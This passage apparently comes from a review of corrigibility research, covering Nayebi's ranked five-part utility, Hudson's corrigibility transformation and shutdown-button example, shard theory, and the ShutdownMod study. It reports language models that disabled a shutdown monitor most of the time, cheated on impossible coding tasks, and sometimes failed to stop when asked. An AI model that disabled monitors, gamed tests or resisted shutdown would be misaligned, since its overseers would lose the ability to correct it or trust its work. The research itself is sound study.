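*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* still has the agent maximize utility but divides that utility into five parts. In order of importance, they reward deferring to people, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Nayebi proves that no single ordinary reward can meet all of Soares and colleagues' requirements across a class of environments. In these environments, the agent can shut itself down or tamper with its reward, and the reward wrongly counts some disasters as good.

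The main theorem about the five-part utility covers a one-round game in which the agent can act at once, wait for a person's decision or switch itself off. If the weights are far enough apart, the agent's best policy is to wait, preserve the off switch, tell the truth and avoid irreversible effects, and to do the task as well as it can within those limits. For instance, if the task score ranges from −10 to 10 with a weight of 1, truthfulness has a weight of 42 and avoiding irreversible effects has a weight of 41, then deference needs a weight above 42 + 20.5 + 10 = 72.5.

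The calculation works only because the task score is bounded. If the score could grow without limit, a large enough task reward would outweigh any fixed weight on deference. This partly supports Pihlakas, since bounded goals are easier to outrank, but the agent waits because deference outranks the task. An ultrastable system has no such ranking, so a low battery and a failed obedience check both trigger the same response, a change in its settings.

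Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. The probability of a safety violation is bounded if engineers learn each part of the utility with small error and the agent plans nearly optimally. No general procedure can decide whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever violate these requirements. Even without an attacker, the guarantee depends on learning accurate measures of things like truthfulness, and a badly trained measure could fail as the robot's motion sensor did.

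### Rewarding an agent for accepting updates

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, alters the reward so that the agent gains nothing by avoiding correction. In the main example, an agent must cross a square that may trigger a request to shut down, but it can first detour to a button that disables such requests. Suppose the direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses any request and 5 if it accepts, and the detour is worth 9. An ordinary agent takes the direct route and refuses. If its designers forbid refusal, it takes the detour.

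Hudson instead lets the agent refuse without penalty, so it has no reason to take the detour. The new reward for each route is what the agent would have received by refusing, plus a small bonus, say 0.1, if it accepts. Taking the direct route and accepting earns 10.1, refusing on the same route earns 10, and accepting after the detour earns 9.1. The agent therefore takes the direct route and accepts a request if one comes.

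Hudson proves that this method makes almost any goal corrigible with no loss of performance before a request arrives. The original goal must not include its own preservation, and the agent must care only about its immediate reward, which it receives as soon as it chooses an action. Every other way of blocking requests must reduce the agent's reward at least slightly. The proof that performance doesn't suffer also assumes that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent has. In a large network, engineers would have to approximate the necessary predictions of future reward.

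Hudson also tested three language models on programming tasks from ImpossibleBench that they could pass only by cheating. The models were to be shut down if a monitor found signs in their reasoning that they intended to cheat. When the instructions mentioned a way to disable the monitor, the models used it 73% of the time on average. When the instructions also described the altered goal, the rate fell to 1%. The models still cheated in about 92% of cases, because the method changes how an agent responds to correction but does not change its original task. Hudson points out that an agent that accepts updates can still do a lot of damage before anyone requests an update.

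Hudson argues that Thornley's proposal may reduce performance, and that an agent that ignores the probability of shutdown may treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. Hudson's method avoids this but needs good predictions of what would have happened if the agent had refused. A blind search makes no such predictions, so it can't use the method directly. The ultrastable robot could get a similar benefit only if its designers kept the button from affecting the variables that drive its search.

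### What shard theory predicts

In shard theory, accepting correction would be one learned influence among many. If training rewarded a model for stopping on request, the model should have acquired an influence towards stopping, strongest in situations like those in training. It would also have influences towards finishing tasks and passing tests. The model might therefore stop at once in a familiar setting but continue when a task is nearly complete or the request has an unusual form.

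Shard theory gives no reason to expect every trained system to be generally averse to shutdown. But an influence that can plan might resist changes that would weaken it, as Pope suggested of the litter robot. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* expects something similar from training, without relying on shard theory. Even in the best case, it expects an AI to end up with "a series of scattered goals centering around alignment", much as people draw different lessons from similar moral upbringings. Developers would then need to keep correcting the system, including any goals that turned out badly.

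*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent language models and found that they usually obeyed a verifiable request to stop, but that failures to stop varied considerably with the model, the task and the form of the request. Shard theory would predict roughly this pattern, although models that misunderstood some requests could also show it.

Correction also affects a released language model differently from the robot with the button. An effective press makes the robot change its settings, so repeated presses can select for settings that make it resist correction. Stopping a language model does not change its weights, so the same selection can begin only if engineers later train it on the interrupted runs.
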